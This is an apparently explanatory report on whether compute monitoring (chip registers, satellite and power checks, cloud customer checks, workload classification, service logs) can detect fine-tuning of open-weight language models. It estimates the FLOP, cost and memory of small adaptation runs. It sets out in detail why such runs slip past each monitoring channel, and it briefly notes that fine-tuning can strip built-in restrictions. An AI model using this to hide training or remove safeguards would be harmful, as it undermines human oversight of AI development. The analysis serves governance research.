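# Can compute monitoring detect the fine-tuning of AI models?

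## Compute monitoring and adaptation runs

Compute monitoring means inferring what AI developers are doing from the physical resources they use: their chips, the buildings that house the chips, the electricity the chips draw and the records of the cloud companies that rent them out. Researchers designed it to find very large training runs, which produce new models from scratch. Much AI development instead involves training an existing model a little further, so that it answers medical questions, writes in a company's house style or drops a restriction that its makers built in. Any such further training, whatever the method, is an adaptation run. An adaptation run can take a few hours on one or two servers, so it is unclear whether compute monitoring would detect it.

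### What an adaptation run changes

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called parameters, and instructions for calculating with them. Engineers also call most of these parameters weights. Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has about eight billion parameters. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces text by predicting one token after another. During training, software compares each prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error.

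Pre-training is the first and by far the largest round of training. It gives the model its general knowledge of language and the world, and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). All later training is called post-training. It includes showing the model good answers to copy, as well as rewarding it for good outputs and penalising it for bad ones. The original developer does a great deal of post-training before releasing a product, but outsiders can do it too if they have access to the model's parameters. Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of an open-weight model.

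Full fine-tuning is an adaptation run that updates every parameter. Adapter training freezes the model and trains a small set of added numbers instead. The best-known version is low-rank adaptation, from *LoRA* (2021). A model's parameters are mostly in large matrices, or rectangular tables of numbers. LoRA leaves such a matrix W unchanged and adds a correction to it, so that the model calculates with W + BA, where B is a tall, narrow matrix with r columns and A is a short, wide one with r rows. Training changes only A and B. If W has d rows and k columns, it holds d × k numbers, while A and B together hold only r × (d + k). For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and an r of 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or one for every 256. On GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, LoRA can cut the number of trained parameters 10,000-fold, and in the LoRA team's tests the results matched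 or beat full fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning General-Purpose Large Language Models for Agricultural Applications* (2026) says that LoRA, and a variant that also compresses the frozen model, have made adaptation feasible for universities, local farm-advice services and small research teams.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A developer can do this with either full fine-tuning or an adapter. It can also require very little data. Bengio and colleagues describe researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a state-of-the-art system.

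Two recent projects, one about farming and one about warfare, started from almost the same model. *AgriGPT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Zhejiang University adapted Qwen3-8B to answer questions about agriculture. The team gathered about 182,000 research papers and 591 books and had a much larger model, DeepSeek-R1, turn them into questions and answers, then check and rewrite the results. This distillation yielded 342,000 question-answer pairs. The team first trained a LoRA adapter on agricultural text, to teach the model crop names and disease terms, and then trained on the pairs. The adapted model outscored eleven general-purpose models, several of them far larger, but on a benchmark the team had built with the same software it used to make the training data.

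*SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026) describes the military project, by a team from two South Korean universities and the defence company Hanwha Systems. The team started with Qwen3-8B-Base, which has only been pre-trained, and used full fine-tuning throughout. They first trained it on about 107 million tokens filtered from 8,119 public US military and government documents, mixed with some ordinary web pages so that the model would not forget its general knowledge. They then trained it on 255,000 questions and answers drawn from military doctrine and a decade of defence news, again mixed with general examples, and finally on pairs of better and worse answers to teach it to prefer the better ones. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about defence rose from 72% to 86%, compared with 78% for Qwen3-30B, a larger model from the same family, and 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5. This benchmark was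 also the team's own, but they kept its source passages out of the training data and had five practitioners from a defence company audit a sample.

Nothing suggests that either project broke a rule. They are useful to compare because they had very different purposes but very similar technical setups.

### Why compute became the thing to monitor

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard case for monitoring the computing power, or compute, used to build AI models. Building a model also takes data, algorithms and people who know how to combine these inputs. Data, algorithms and finished models are files, which are easy to copy and hard to keep from anyone. Chips are physical objects that an authority can count and deny to a buyer, and a large run needs thousands of them in a data centre that uses a lot of electricity.

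The size of a training run is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, the number of arithmetic steps it takes. A compute threshold is an amount of training FLOP above which a law or agreement imposes duties or a ban. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, set one at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Computing capacity is usually measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip, which performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Running continuously at that speed, one H100 would need about 3,200 years to reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. To finish in three months, a developer would need around 13,000 H100s, and more in practice, because chips in a real cluster spend part of their time waiting for data.

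Few companies can make such chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips depend on, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. An inspector tracking every new AI chip from the factory to its destination would have to start at only a handful of factories.

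Tim Hwang drew attention to the political importance of compute in 2018. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), whose title refers to a DeepMind language model, gave the first detailed design for monitoring compute to verify rules on training. In this design, software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the parameters in the chip's memory. The developer records enough about each training run to prove to an inspector how those parameters came about. The authorities also track the supply of chips so that nobody can secretly assemble a large stock.

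Shavit's proposal covers large runs and excludes small-scale training, though Shavit acknowledges that fine-tuning can also do harm. The proposal is limited this way because inspectors cannot examine every chip. They take a random sample and rely on a large run having left snapshots on many chips. Suppose a country has 10,000 chips and inspectors examine 50. If a forbidden run used 1,000 chips, the sample has a more than 99% chance of including at least one of them. If the run used eight, the chance is about 4%.

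Sastry and colleagues also acknowledged this limit. They expected that small-scale uses of compute with major risks, such as specialised military AI, would need other approaches. The limit is partly deliberate, since they also advised governments to exclude small-scale computing from compute controls, as one of several safeguards against the threats to privacy and the concentration of power that such controls could bring.

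Fine-tuning's small compute needs matter more when a model's weights are open. Pre-training requires large numbers of scarce chips, and Alibaba had already done it for Qwen3-8B. The farming team and the defence team both downloaded the resulting weights, so chip controls could at most have affected the fine-tuning, a small part of the total work.

### Five places to look

An adaptation run might still leave a trace somewhere. There are five channels through which an outsider could hope to pick it up:

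- Chip registers and location checks show who owns a chip and whether it is where its owner says it is.
- Satellite and power monitoring picks up the cooling equipment, heat and electricity demand of a data centre.
- Cloud customer checks, or know-your-customer (KYC) rules, oblige a company that rents out computers to establish who its customers are and, in some versions, what they want the computers for.
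- Workload classification uses signals such as power draw, network traffic or activity on the chip to decide whether the chip is training a model, running one or doing something else.
- Service logs are the records of a company that runs models for others, including the questions customers send and the training jobs they order.

The first four come from work on large runs. *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, for instance, examines ten methods aimed at unauthorised data centres and unauthorised training, such as runs above a FLOP threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight proposals for international agreements and found a register of chip locations in seven, satellites in six and customer checks for compute providers in two. Inspectors want workload classification so that permitted work can carry on. Switching off every suspicious chip would stop a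 violation, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that it would also stop a great deal of valuable and permitted work. Some of the raw signals are already available. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, notes that cloud providers commonly collect light-touch data about their customers' workloads.

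Service logs are another kind of evidence, which no category in Koopmanschap and Barten's tables covers. They matter because a customer can adapt a model without owning or renting a chip. In hosted fine-tuning, the customer supplies the data and settings, and the provider carries out the run. The provider therefore holds the training data itself, which no satellite or power meter could supply. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) describes Microsoft's hosted service for OpenAI's models, which a programmer can use to fine-tune a model with a few commands. But these logs exist only if the customer uses a hosted service. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 40 full fine-tuning runs on an open-weight OpenAI model to suit it to military tasks, and none of that training had to pass through OpenAI's servers.

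### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Detecting a training run involves at least three separate findings, though discussions of monitoring often treat them as one. Evidence for one finding may be worthless for establishing the next.

Registers, location checks and satellites are used to establish whether chips are present at a site, and they work best where chips gather in large numbers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite counts by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. However, Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres accounts for only 15% of the chips. Knowing who owns a chip does not establish which building it is in, let alone what it is used for.

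Sastry and colleagues noted that most AI computing power goes into running finished models, so a busy chip is weak evidence of training. To run a model, a chip passes tokens through the model's matrices to produce a prediction. To train one, it does the same, then works backwards through the matrices to calculate how each trainable parameter contributed to the error, and adjusts it. An outside observer has to recognise these extra steps, and Shavit saw no simple way to tell training from other work. Distillation makes this harder because part of the work is running the stronger model to produce training examples, possibly weeks earlier and in another company's data centre.

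Whether the training is prohibited depends on the rule. If the rule is a compute threshold, the earlier findings nearly settle the question, because a run that trains on enough chips for long enough crosses the threshold whatever the model is for. This is probably why writing about large runs so often merges the three questions. If the rule is about purpose, an inspector needs the data, the finished model or somebody who knows what the project was for. If the farming team and the defence team had used the same method on the same server, the chips would have performed the same kinds of multiplication on different lists of tokens. Shavit had made the same point about training in general, that harmful and harmless runs show no visible difference.

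A detector that identifies adaptation runs can do damage when officials use it to decide which runs are illegal. Suppose it recognises every adaptation run perfectly, but the law forbids only a few of them. It would flag every model adapted for farming along with the one adapted for weapons. Its false-positive rate, the share of permitted activity it wrongly flags, would be 100% for permitted adaptation runs.

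## The compute, power and cost of an adaptation run

The size of an adaptation run limits what any of these channels could detect. Anyone can quickly estimate that size from the number of parameters, the number of tokens and the speed of the chips.

### Six operations per parameter per token

Almost all the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication. In the forward pass, a chip processes each token by multiplying each parameter by an incoming number and adding the product to a running total. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) therefore counts two FLOP per parameter per token, one for the multiplication and one for the addition.

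The backward pass that training adds consists of two more calculations of the same size. One finds how the error would change if the numbers flowing into each layer changed, because the layers before it need that information. The other finds each parameter's gradient, the contribution to the error that guides its adjustment. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models of Earth-observation data, gives the sum for a layer with n parameters: 2n for the forward pass, 2n for the signal to earlier layers and 2n for the gradients, or 6n per token. For a whole model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

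training FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

Engineers call this the 6ND rule. It leaves out attention, the part of the model that compares each token with others in the same text, which takes more compute as texts get longer. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) compares the rule with a fuller count for Meta's Llama 2 models on texts of 4,096 tokens. The fuller count is 12% higher for the 7-billion-parameter model and 20% higher for the 70-billion-parameter model. Errors of that size hardly matter here, since the runs in this section differ by factors of hundreds or thousands.

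Adapter training needs about four operations instead of six. The frozen parameters still take part in the forward pass, and the error signal still has to travel back through them to reach the adapters in earlier layers. But nobody is going to adjust them, so the chip can skip their gradients. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* works this out for a square matrix with N rows and N columns. Full fine-tuning takes 3N² multiply-add pairs per token, and LoRA with rank R takes 2N² + 6NR. For the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and rank of 8 used as an example earlier, the 6NR term adds only 0.6% to the 2N². The 4ND rule follows:

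adapter training FLOP ≈ 4 × N × D

LoRA thus cuts the arithmetic by only a third, even though the adapter is small. It reduces memory use by more, which the next section covers.

In a mixture-of-experts model, most of the parameters sit in parallel blocks called experts, and a small routing network sends each token to only a few of them. The other experts require no arithmetic for that token, so N in both rules should count only the active parameters. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), also counted only active parameters when it estimated compute. It included half the parameters of Google's T5 because that model has two halves and each token passes through only one.

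### Three reference runs

The three runs below are invented, but their sizes are realistic. For example, the first stage of the Korean military project trained an eight-billion-parameter model on about 107 million tokens. One pass over that text would take about 5 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, which falls between runs A and B.

Run A trains an adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens. The 4ND rule gives 4 × (8 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × 10<sup>7</sup>, or 3.2 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP. An Nvidia RTX 4090, a gaming card, is rated at about 165 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Training never reaches the rated speed, because chips spend time fetching data and waiting for one another. At 40% utilisation, meaning 40% of the rated speed, the card finishes run A in about 80 minutes.

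Run B fully fine-tunes a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens, which takes 6 × (7 × 10<sup>10</sup>) × 10<sup>8</sup> = 4.2 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP. Sixteen H100s at 40% utilisation together perform about 6.3 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, so the run takes about 1.8 hours, or about 30 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour).

Run C trains an adapter for a mixture-of-experts model on a billion tokens. The model has a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, so the run takes 4 × (3.2 × 10<sup>10</sup>) × 10<sup>9</sup>, or about 1.3 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP. Counting all trillion parameters would give a figure 31 times too high. The run uses eight H200s, which are as fast as H100s but have more memory. Utilisation is assumed to be only 20%, because tokens have to move between chips to reach their experts and each expert gets a small batch of work. At that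 rate, the run takes about 22.5 hours.

| Run | Training | FLOP | Hardware and time | Rental cost | Power draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Adapter, 8 billion parameters, 10 million tokens | 3.2 × 10<sup>17</sup> | One RTX 4090, 80 minutes | About $0.60 | About 0.6 kW |
| B | Full fine-tuning, 70 billion parameters, 100 million tokens | 4.2 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 16 H100s, 1.8 hours | About $90 | About 20 kW |
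| C | Adapter, 32 billion active parameters of a trillion, 1 billion tokens | 1.3 × 10<sup>20</sup> | Eight H200s, 22.5 hours | About $1,200 | About 10 kW |

All three token counts include repeats, so a dataset that the model trains on three times counts three times. The durations cover one successful run and exclude data preparation, failed attempts and testing afterwards.

Utilisation is the least certain assumption. If run B reached only 20%, it would take 3.7 hours and nearly 60 GPU-hours, and it would cost twice as much, but its FLOP count would not change. A rule based on FLOP would therefore treat the efficient and inefficient versions of the run the same, even though a cloud company would bill the inefficient one for twice as many GPU-hours.

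### What the runs cost to rent

At late-2026 rental prices, a small organisation could afford all three runs, and anybody could afford run A. On 3 December the *Cloud GPU Rental Live $/GB VRAM-hr & $/GPU-hr Index (Spot & On-Demand)* listed RTX 4090s at about 46 cents an hour per card, so run A would cost about 60 cents. On the older RTX 3090, at 17 to 22 cents an hour, the run would take about three hours and cost roughly the same.

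EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives an H100 price of $2.95 an hour in late November, at which run B would cost $87. Prices vary considerably between sellers. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that, in mid-October, an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74 while the median advertised price was $3.53. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), in an update from October 2026, lists rates from $1.49 to $6.98, at which run B would cost between $44 and $206.

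Run C is harder to price. EconoTimes reported an H200 price of $6.88 an hour, after a rise of nearly 15% in a week, and at that rate the run would cost about $1,240. Seven weeks earlier, Mills (2026), in *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri*, a post for the rental company Massed Compute, listed the H200 NVL at $3.62 an hour. That version of the chip is somewhat slower, but run C would still cost less than $800 on it.

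Real projects rarely stop at one run. FitzGerald and colleagues made more than 40 full fine-tuning runs for their military model. Forty copies of run B would cost about $3,500, which would not stand out in a company's accounts. Even a project with a lot of trial and error would spend far more on staff than on chips.

### Checking the rules against real runs

The durations above depend on a guess about utilisation, which published runs can test. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fully fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 worked solutions to hard problems. Training made five passes over the data and took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. If a solution averages 5,000 tokens, the model processed 25 million tokens, and the 6ND rule gives about 4.8 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP. At 40% utilisation, that should have taken 13 minutes. The run took twice as long, which corresponds to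 20% utilisation. The 40% assumed for run B is therefore optimistic for a small job, but run B would still finish in an afternoon at the lower rate.

The calculation fits reinforcement learning much less well. The model writes several answers to each problem, software scores them, and the update makes the better answers more likely. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) uses 6ND, or six operations per parameter per token, for the update. Writing the answers takes another forward pass, so the total is closer to eight.

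The Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, starting from a pre-trained model with 37 billion active parameters. According to Thinking Machines, training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or 5.3 million answers in all. If the answers averaged 10,000 tokens, the run took about 1.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, nearly 400 times as much as run B. DeepSeek reported that it used 512 H800s for about 198 hours. The H800 is a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, with the same arithmetic speed but slower connections between chips.

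At 40% utilisation, those chips should have finished in less than a day. They took more than eight, which implies a utilisation of only about 4%. This figure depends on a guess about the length of the answers, but that guess would have to be wrong by a factor of nine to explain the whole difference. Much of the difference probably comes from generating the answers. A model produces them one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to fetch the parameters from memory again, so its arithmetic units are idle much of the time. Reinforcement learning can therefore occupy many more chips, for much longer, than its FLOP count suggests. That should make it somewhat easier to notice than supervised training with the same FLOP.

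### What the runs look like from outside

An eight-chip H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, so run B's two servers draw about 20. Cooling and other overheads add to this. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts a data center's total power at typically 1.3 times that of its computing equipment, which would bring run B to about 26 kilowatts. It also equates one gigawatt with the demand of around a million American homes, so run B's servers draw about as much power as 20 homes for less than two hours.

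Organisations that use satellite images to find data centres look for sites much larger than an adaptation run requires. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* names two of these organisations, Epoch AI and the research firm SemiAnalysis, which sells its results to companies. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, analysts start with news, company announcements and earlier research, then search satellite images for three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units on the roof or around the building, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. They also read building and air-quality permits. They use the number and size of the cooling fans to estimate how much power the computers inside can draw.

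As of December 2026, Epoch AI covered 96 data centres with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of computing equipment, an average of about 157 megawatts. Run B would use about 1/8,000 of that average. Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with a total capacity of about 210 megawatts at one building of Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska. One of those towers could remove the heat from 1,500 simultaneous copies of run B.

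The estimates are far too coarse to show a change that small. Where Epoch AI could compare its cooling model's estimate with another figure, the estimate was between 77% and 118% of that figure. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the site's computing equipment at 237 megawatts. An error of 23% there would be about 55 megawatts, more than 2,700 times the draw of run B. Better images would not solve this, because cooling equipment indicates how much computing a building can support, and the same equipment is there whether the chips are adapting a model, serving customers or sitting idle.

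The search can miss small sites altogether. Epoch AI estimates that its catalogue covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. That is well above the 15% of chips in the count that Koopmanschap and Barten cited, but Epoch AI says the many data centres below 100 megawatts could still be significant in total. Some large buildings are also hard to assess from outside, such as Amazon's standard design, which has no obvious external fans and can hold tens of thousands of chips. Run B's two servers would fit in a single rack in a university basement or a rented corner of an ordinary data centre.

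Thermal imaging does not help much either. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to tell whether a large data centre has started operating. Twenty kilowatts of heat is about what the midday sun delivers to 20 square metres of roof, and in a shared building it would mix with the heat from everything else. Run A would add less heat to a house than a boiling electric kettle.

Grid records work best for large new connections, because utilities have to plan for them. Epoch AI draws on one American grid operator's reports of new demand, many of which concern large data centres. Run B would show up on a small office's electricity meter, but so would three home chargers for electric cars. The whole run uses about 37 kilowatt-hours, roughly what an American home uses in a day and a half. A meter reading every few minutes might reveal an unusually steady load, but it could not by itself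 show that the load was a computer, let alone one training a model.

Even R1-Zero's 512 chips, in 64 servers, would draw about 640 kilowatts, hundreds of times less than an average site in Epoch AI's catalogue.

### When adaptation is no longer small

The definition of an adaptation run sets no limit on its size. In ordinary fine-tuning, the supply of good examples usually keeps a run short. Reinforcement learning loosens that limit because the model writes its own training text, and a developer with more chips can generate more answers to the same problems. In one experiment, Thinking Machines used about 10,000 mathematics problems and drew 32 answers to each, producing about 320,000 pieces of training text.

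R1-Zero's reinforcement learning still used far less compute than pre-training the model it started from. DeepSeek pre-trained that model on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out to 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP under the 6ND rule, about 200 times the estimate for the reinforcement learning. Some frontier laboratories have since narrowed this gap considerably. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it said that the model's reinforcement learning was on the scale of pre-training and had used its cluster of 200,000 chips. It gave no FLOP count, so outsiders cannot check how close the two stages were in compute.

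At the power per chip assumed for run B, a cluster of that size would draw about 250 megawatts, more than the average site in Epoch AI's catalogue. Satellites can find a building like that, so the largest adaptation runs take place in the kind of facility that compute monitoring was designed to watch. Runs A, B and C do not need such a facility. Whether they count towards a legal threshold depends on how each law treats changes to an existing model, but even run C, the biggest of the three, is almost 800,000 times smaller than one of the largest thresholds, the 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in President Biden's order.

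## The memory and hardware an adaptation run needs

Memory usually determines what hardware a developer needs, because an adaptation run cannot start without enough of it, while slow hardware only makes the run take longer. The memory estimate again begins with the number of parameters, this time multiplied by the bytes each one occupies during training. A byte is eight bits, so a 16-bit number takes two bytes. A billion bytes make a gigabyte (GB), and a thousand gigabytes make a terabyte (TB).

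### Sixteen bytes per parameter

Most developers train language models in mixed precision. The chip multiplies 16-bit numbers, which is fast, while the software keeps a more precise 32-bit copy of each parameter so that rounding doesn't erase small adjustments. The optimiser, usually Adam, computes these adjustments from the gradients. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average of recent gradients and another of their squares, and uses both to calculate how far to move the parameter.

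*ZeRO* (2019), a paper on spreading training across many chips, calculates that training needs 16 bytes of memory for each parameter: 2 for its 16-bit copy, 2 for its gradient, 4 for its 32-bit copy and 4 for each of the two averages kept by the Adam optimizer. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has 1.5 billion parameters, which fill only 3 GB in 16-bit form. Standard software still could not train it on a 32 GB chip, where the 16 bytes per parameter would take up 24 GB. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses the same 16-byte total.

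Adapter training needs far less memory. The frozen parameters need no gradients, 32-bit copies or averages, so each takes only 2 bytes. The adapter's own parameters need the full 16 bytes each, but there are usually few of them. Thinking Machines count about 3 million parameters for an adapter of rank 1 on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which take up 48 megabytes. At rank 256, the adapter has 700 million parameters and needs about 11 GB, compared with 16 GB for the frozen model. Developers can also compress the frozen parameters to 4 bits, or half a byte, each.

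| Model size | Full fine-tuning (16 bytes) | Adapter on a 16-bit model (2 bytes) | Adapter on a 4-bit model (0.5 bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 128 GB | 16 GB | 4 GB |
| 70 billion | 1.12 TB | 140 GB | 35 GB |
| 671 billion | 10.7 TB | 1.34 TB | 336 GB |
| 1 trillion | 16 TB | 2 TB | 500 GB |

For a mixture-of-experts model, these figures include every parameter, active or not, because all the experts have to be in memory in case the next token needs different ones.

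Memory determines the hardware used in the earlier examples. One H100 could do run B's arithmetic in about 30 hours, but it has only 80 GB of memory. Sixteen H100s (also the cluster limit in one verification proposal) have 1,280 GB, which is just enough for the 1.12 TB run B needs and some working space. Run C's eight H200s have about 1,130 GB in total, so the trillion-parameter model fits only in compressed form. AMD's *Supercharging AI and HPC* lists 2 TB for a server with eight of its MI325X chips. An uncompressed trillion-parameter model would fill that server, but DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, would fit with room to spare.

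Fully fine-tuning the largest models takes so much memory that a developer needs a sizeable cluster. It would take at least 135 H100s for DeepSeek-V3 and 200 for a trillion-parameter model. The 72-chip Nvidia rack that GIGABYTE (2026) advertises has up to 13.5 TB of accelerator memory, which is not enough for the trillion-parameter model. Two hundred H100s would draw about 250 kilowatts, less than half as much as the 512 chips that trained R1-Zero.

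The table leaves out activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass that the backward pass uses again. They grow with the amount of text a chip processes at once, and with long texts they can take up more memory than everything else, as *InternEvo* (2024) notes. To reduce this, developers often save only the input to each layer and recalculate the rest during the backward pass. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, each taking in 4,096 numbers per token, so the saved inputs come to about 0.3 MB per token. That is 1.2 GB for a text of 4,096 tokens and nearly 10 GB for one of 32,768.

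*InternEvo* puts the extra compute for recalculation at about 30%, which is roughly what one more forward pass adds under the 6ND rule. Adapter training uses only four operations per parameter per token instead of six, so the same pass adds 50%. With it, Run A would take two hours instead of 80 minutes.

### Compression and offloading

Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so storing parameters in four bits loses information. To limit the loss, the software divides the parameters into small blocks and gives each block its own scaling constant. *QLoRA* (2023) made this approach practical for adapter training. A model's parameters tend to follow a bell curve centered on zero, so QLoRA's 4-bit format spaces its 16 values more closely there. During training, the chip expands each block to 16 bits, multiplies with it and passes the error signal through it to the adapters, leaving the 4-bit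 parameters unchanged.

QLoRA saves memory in two further ways. It compresses the scaling constants too, and it moves optimiser data into the computer's ordinary memory when a long text causes a spike in memory use. With these methods, the team trained a 33-billion-parameter model on a single 24 GB card and a 65-billion-parameter model on a 48 GB card. At half a byte each, the frozen parameters take 16.5 GB and 32.5 GB. On two collections of language tasks, the results matched those of 16-bit LoRA and full fine-tuning.

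The method is still in use. *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation* (2026) applies it to predicting what proteins do, and describes how it allows a multi-billion-parameter model to be trained on one commodity graphics card. That project also stores Adam's averages in 8 bits instead of 32. The same change would cut full fine-tuning from 16 bytes per parameter to 10, so a determined developer could manage with less memory than the normal practice shown in the table's first column.

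Offloading stores some of the numbers outside the accelerator without making them less exact. Accelerators have a limited amount of very fast memory, while an ordinary server can hold much more of a slower, cheaper kind. *Systems for Parallel and Distributed Large-Model Deep Learning Training* (2023) describes a version of ZeRO that leaves the 16-bit parameters on the accelerator and keeps the 32-bit copies and Adam's averages in ordinary memory. The accelerator sends the gradients to the server's main processor, which calculates the adjustments. The new 16-bit values then travel back while the accelerator keeps calculating.

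For a 70-billion-parameter model, this moves 840 GB of the 1.12 TB off the accelerators. Run B would then fit on one eight-chip server instead of two, though the transfers would slow it down. The server can be an ordinary commercial model. ASRock Rack's *2026Q3 AMD EPYC 9005 Catalog* (2026) lists an eight-accelerator server with 24 memory slots that take up to 256 GB each, about 6 TB in total.

### Adapting the largest models on small machines

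KVCache-AI's *KTransformers Fine-Tuning × LLaMA-Factory Integration* reports measurements from training adapters for DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model. The training used KTransformers, which its developers had combined with LLaMA-Factory, a popular fine-tuning tool. KTransformers divides the model between graphics cards, which handle attention, and a server's main processor, which does the experts' calculations. The experts stay in ordinary memory, and their calculations are light for any one token.

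The test machine had one model of Intel server processor and two RTX 4090s. Training used about 70 GB of GPU memory and 1.2 to 1.3 TB of ordinary memory, or 1.27 to 1.37 TB in total. The 2-byte rule gives 1.34 TB. The cards had 48 GB each, twice what Nvidia puts on an RTX 4090, so they were presumably modified. KVCache-AI states that two to four standard cards are enough, but two would have only 48 GB between them, so the minimum seems to be three.

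The drawback is that the machine is slow. It processed about 40 tokens a second, so training on 10 million tokens would take nearly three days, the s1 project's estimated 25 million tokens would take a week, and a billion tokens, as in run C, would take more than nine months instead of 22.5 hours. This kind of machine therefore suits small datasets, which can be enough to change a model's behaviour noticeably. After training, DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about medicine in Africa rose from 58% to 79%, and another adapter made it talk consistently like an anime cat girl. The developers used no more than 20,000 examples at a time and present the results as evidence that the system works, without drawing wider conclusions about training quality.

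KTransformers has since become faster. noze's *KTransformers* reports about 3.7 training iterations a second for DeepSeek-V3 on four RTX 4090s with roughly 80 GB of memory in total, which it describes as six to twelve times faster than comparable alternatives. Iterations can contain very different amounts of text, so this figure does not convert directly into tokens per second.

Better software has reduced the requirements further for smaller models. Unsloth is another program that saves memory in fine-tuning. On a DeepSeek model with about 14 billion parameters, KVCache-AI measured 32 GB of card memory with Hugging Face's standard software, just under 10 GB with Unsloth and about 6 GB with KTransformers. Unsloth did not support the 671-billion-parameter model in that comparison.

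Some desktop computers do not have separate fast and ordinary memory. In Nvidia's DGX Spark, the main processor and graphics chip share 128 GB. Nvidia's *One interface for supervised, RLHF, and parameter-efficient training* gives owners step-by-step instructions for training a LoRA adapter on a Qwen3 model. According to the table, a 70-billion-parameter model would fit in the Spark's memory at 4 bits but not at 16.

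### What adapter training gives up

Most of these savings depend on adapters, so they matter less if adapters produce much worse models. In the most thorough comparison, Thinking Machines trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on an instruction-following dataset and a reasoning dataset, using ranks from 1 to 512. For every setup, they also searched for the best learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment. LoRA worked best at about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, so a test that used the same rate for both could easily make LoRA look worse than it is.

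LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, but fell behind once the dataset held more information than the adapter could store. Thinking Machines cite an estimate that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, and put the information in typical training text at around 1 bit per token. On those figures, the rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B could store about 6 million tokens and the rank-256 adapter about 1.4 billion. These limits are for memorising the whole dataset, and a model can learn something useful without doing that. The Korean military team used full fine-tuning on its 107 million tokens, but by this measure an adapter of about rank 20 could have stored them.

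Reinforcement learning needs even less capacity, because each answer receives a single score. In the mathematics experiment with 320,000 answers, training supplied at most about 320,000 bits of information. A rank-1 adapter has ten times that many parameters, and it matched full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines predict that an adapter could also reproduce DeepSeek's R1-Zero, but they did not test this.

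In these tests, LoRA did worse when each adjustment used a large batch of examples, and a higher rank did not help. It also did worse when the team attached adapters only to the attention layers, as the original LoRA paper had recommended. Developers can avoid both problems by changing the batch size and the choice of layers.

A separate test by Baseten (2025), a company that hosts models, had similar results. The task was writing up clinical notes, and the largest dataset had 30,000 examples of about 6,000 tokens each. Adapters of rank 8 and above kept up with full fine-tuning throughout, while ranks 1 and 4 fell behind on the largest dataset.

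However, the two methods can score equally and still change a model's parameters in different ways. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) compared the trained parameters using singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into components and ranks them by strength, and found very different structures after the two kinds of training. Two models that do equally well on the task their developer cared about could therefore still behave differently on other tasks.

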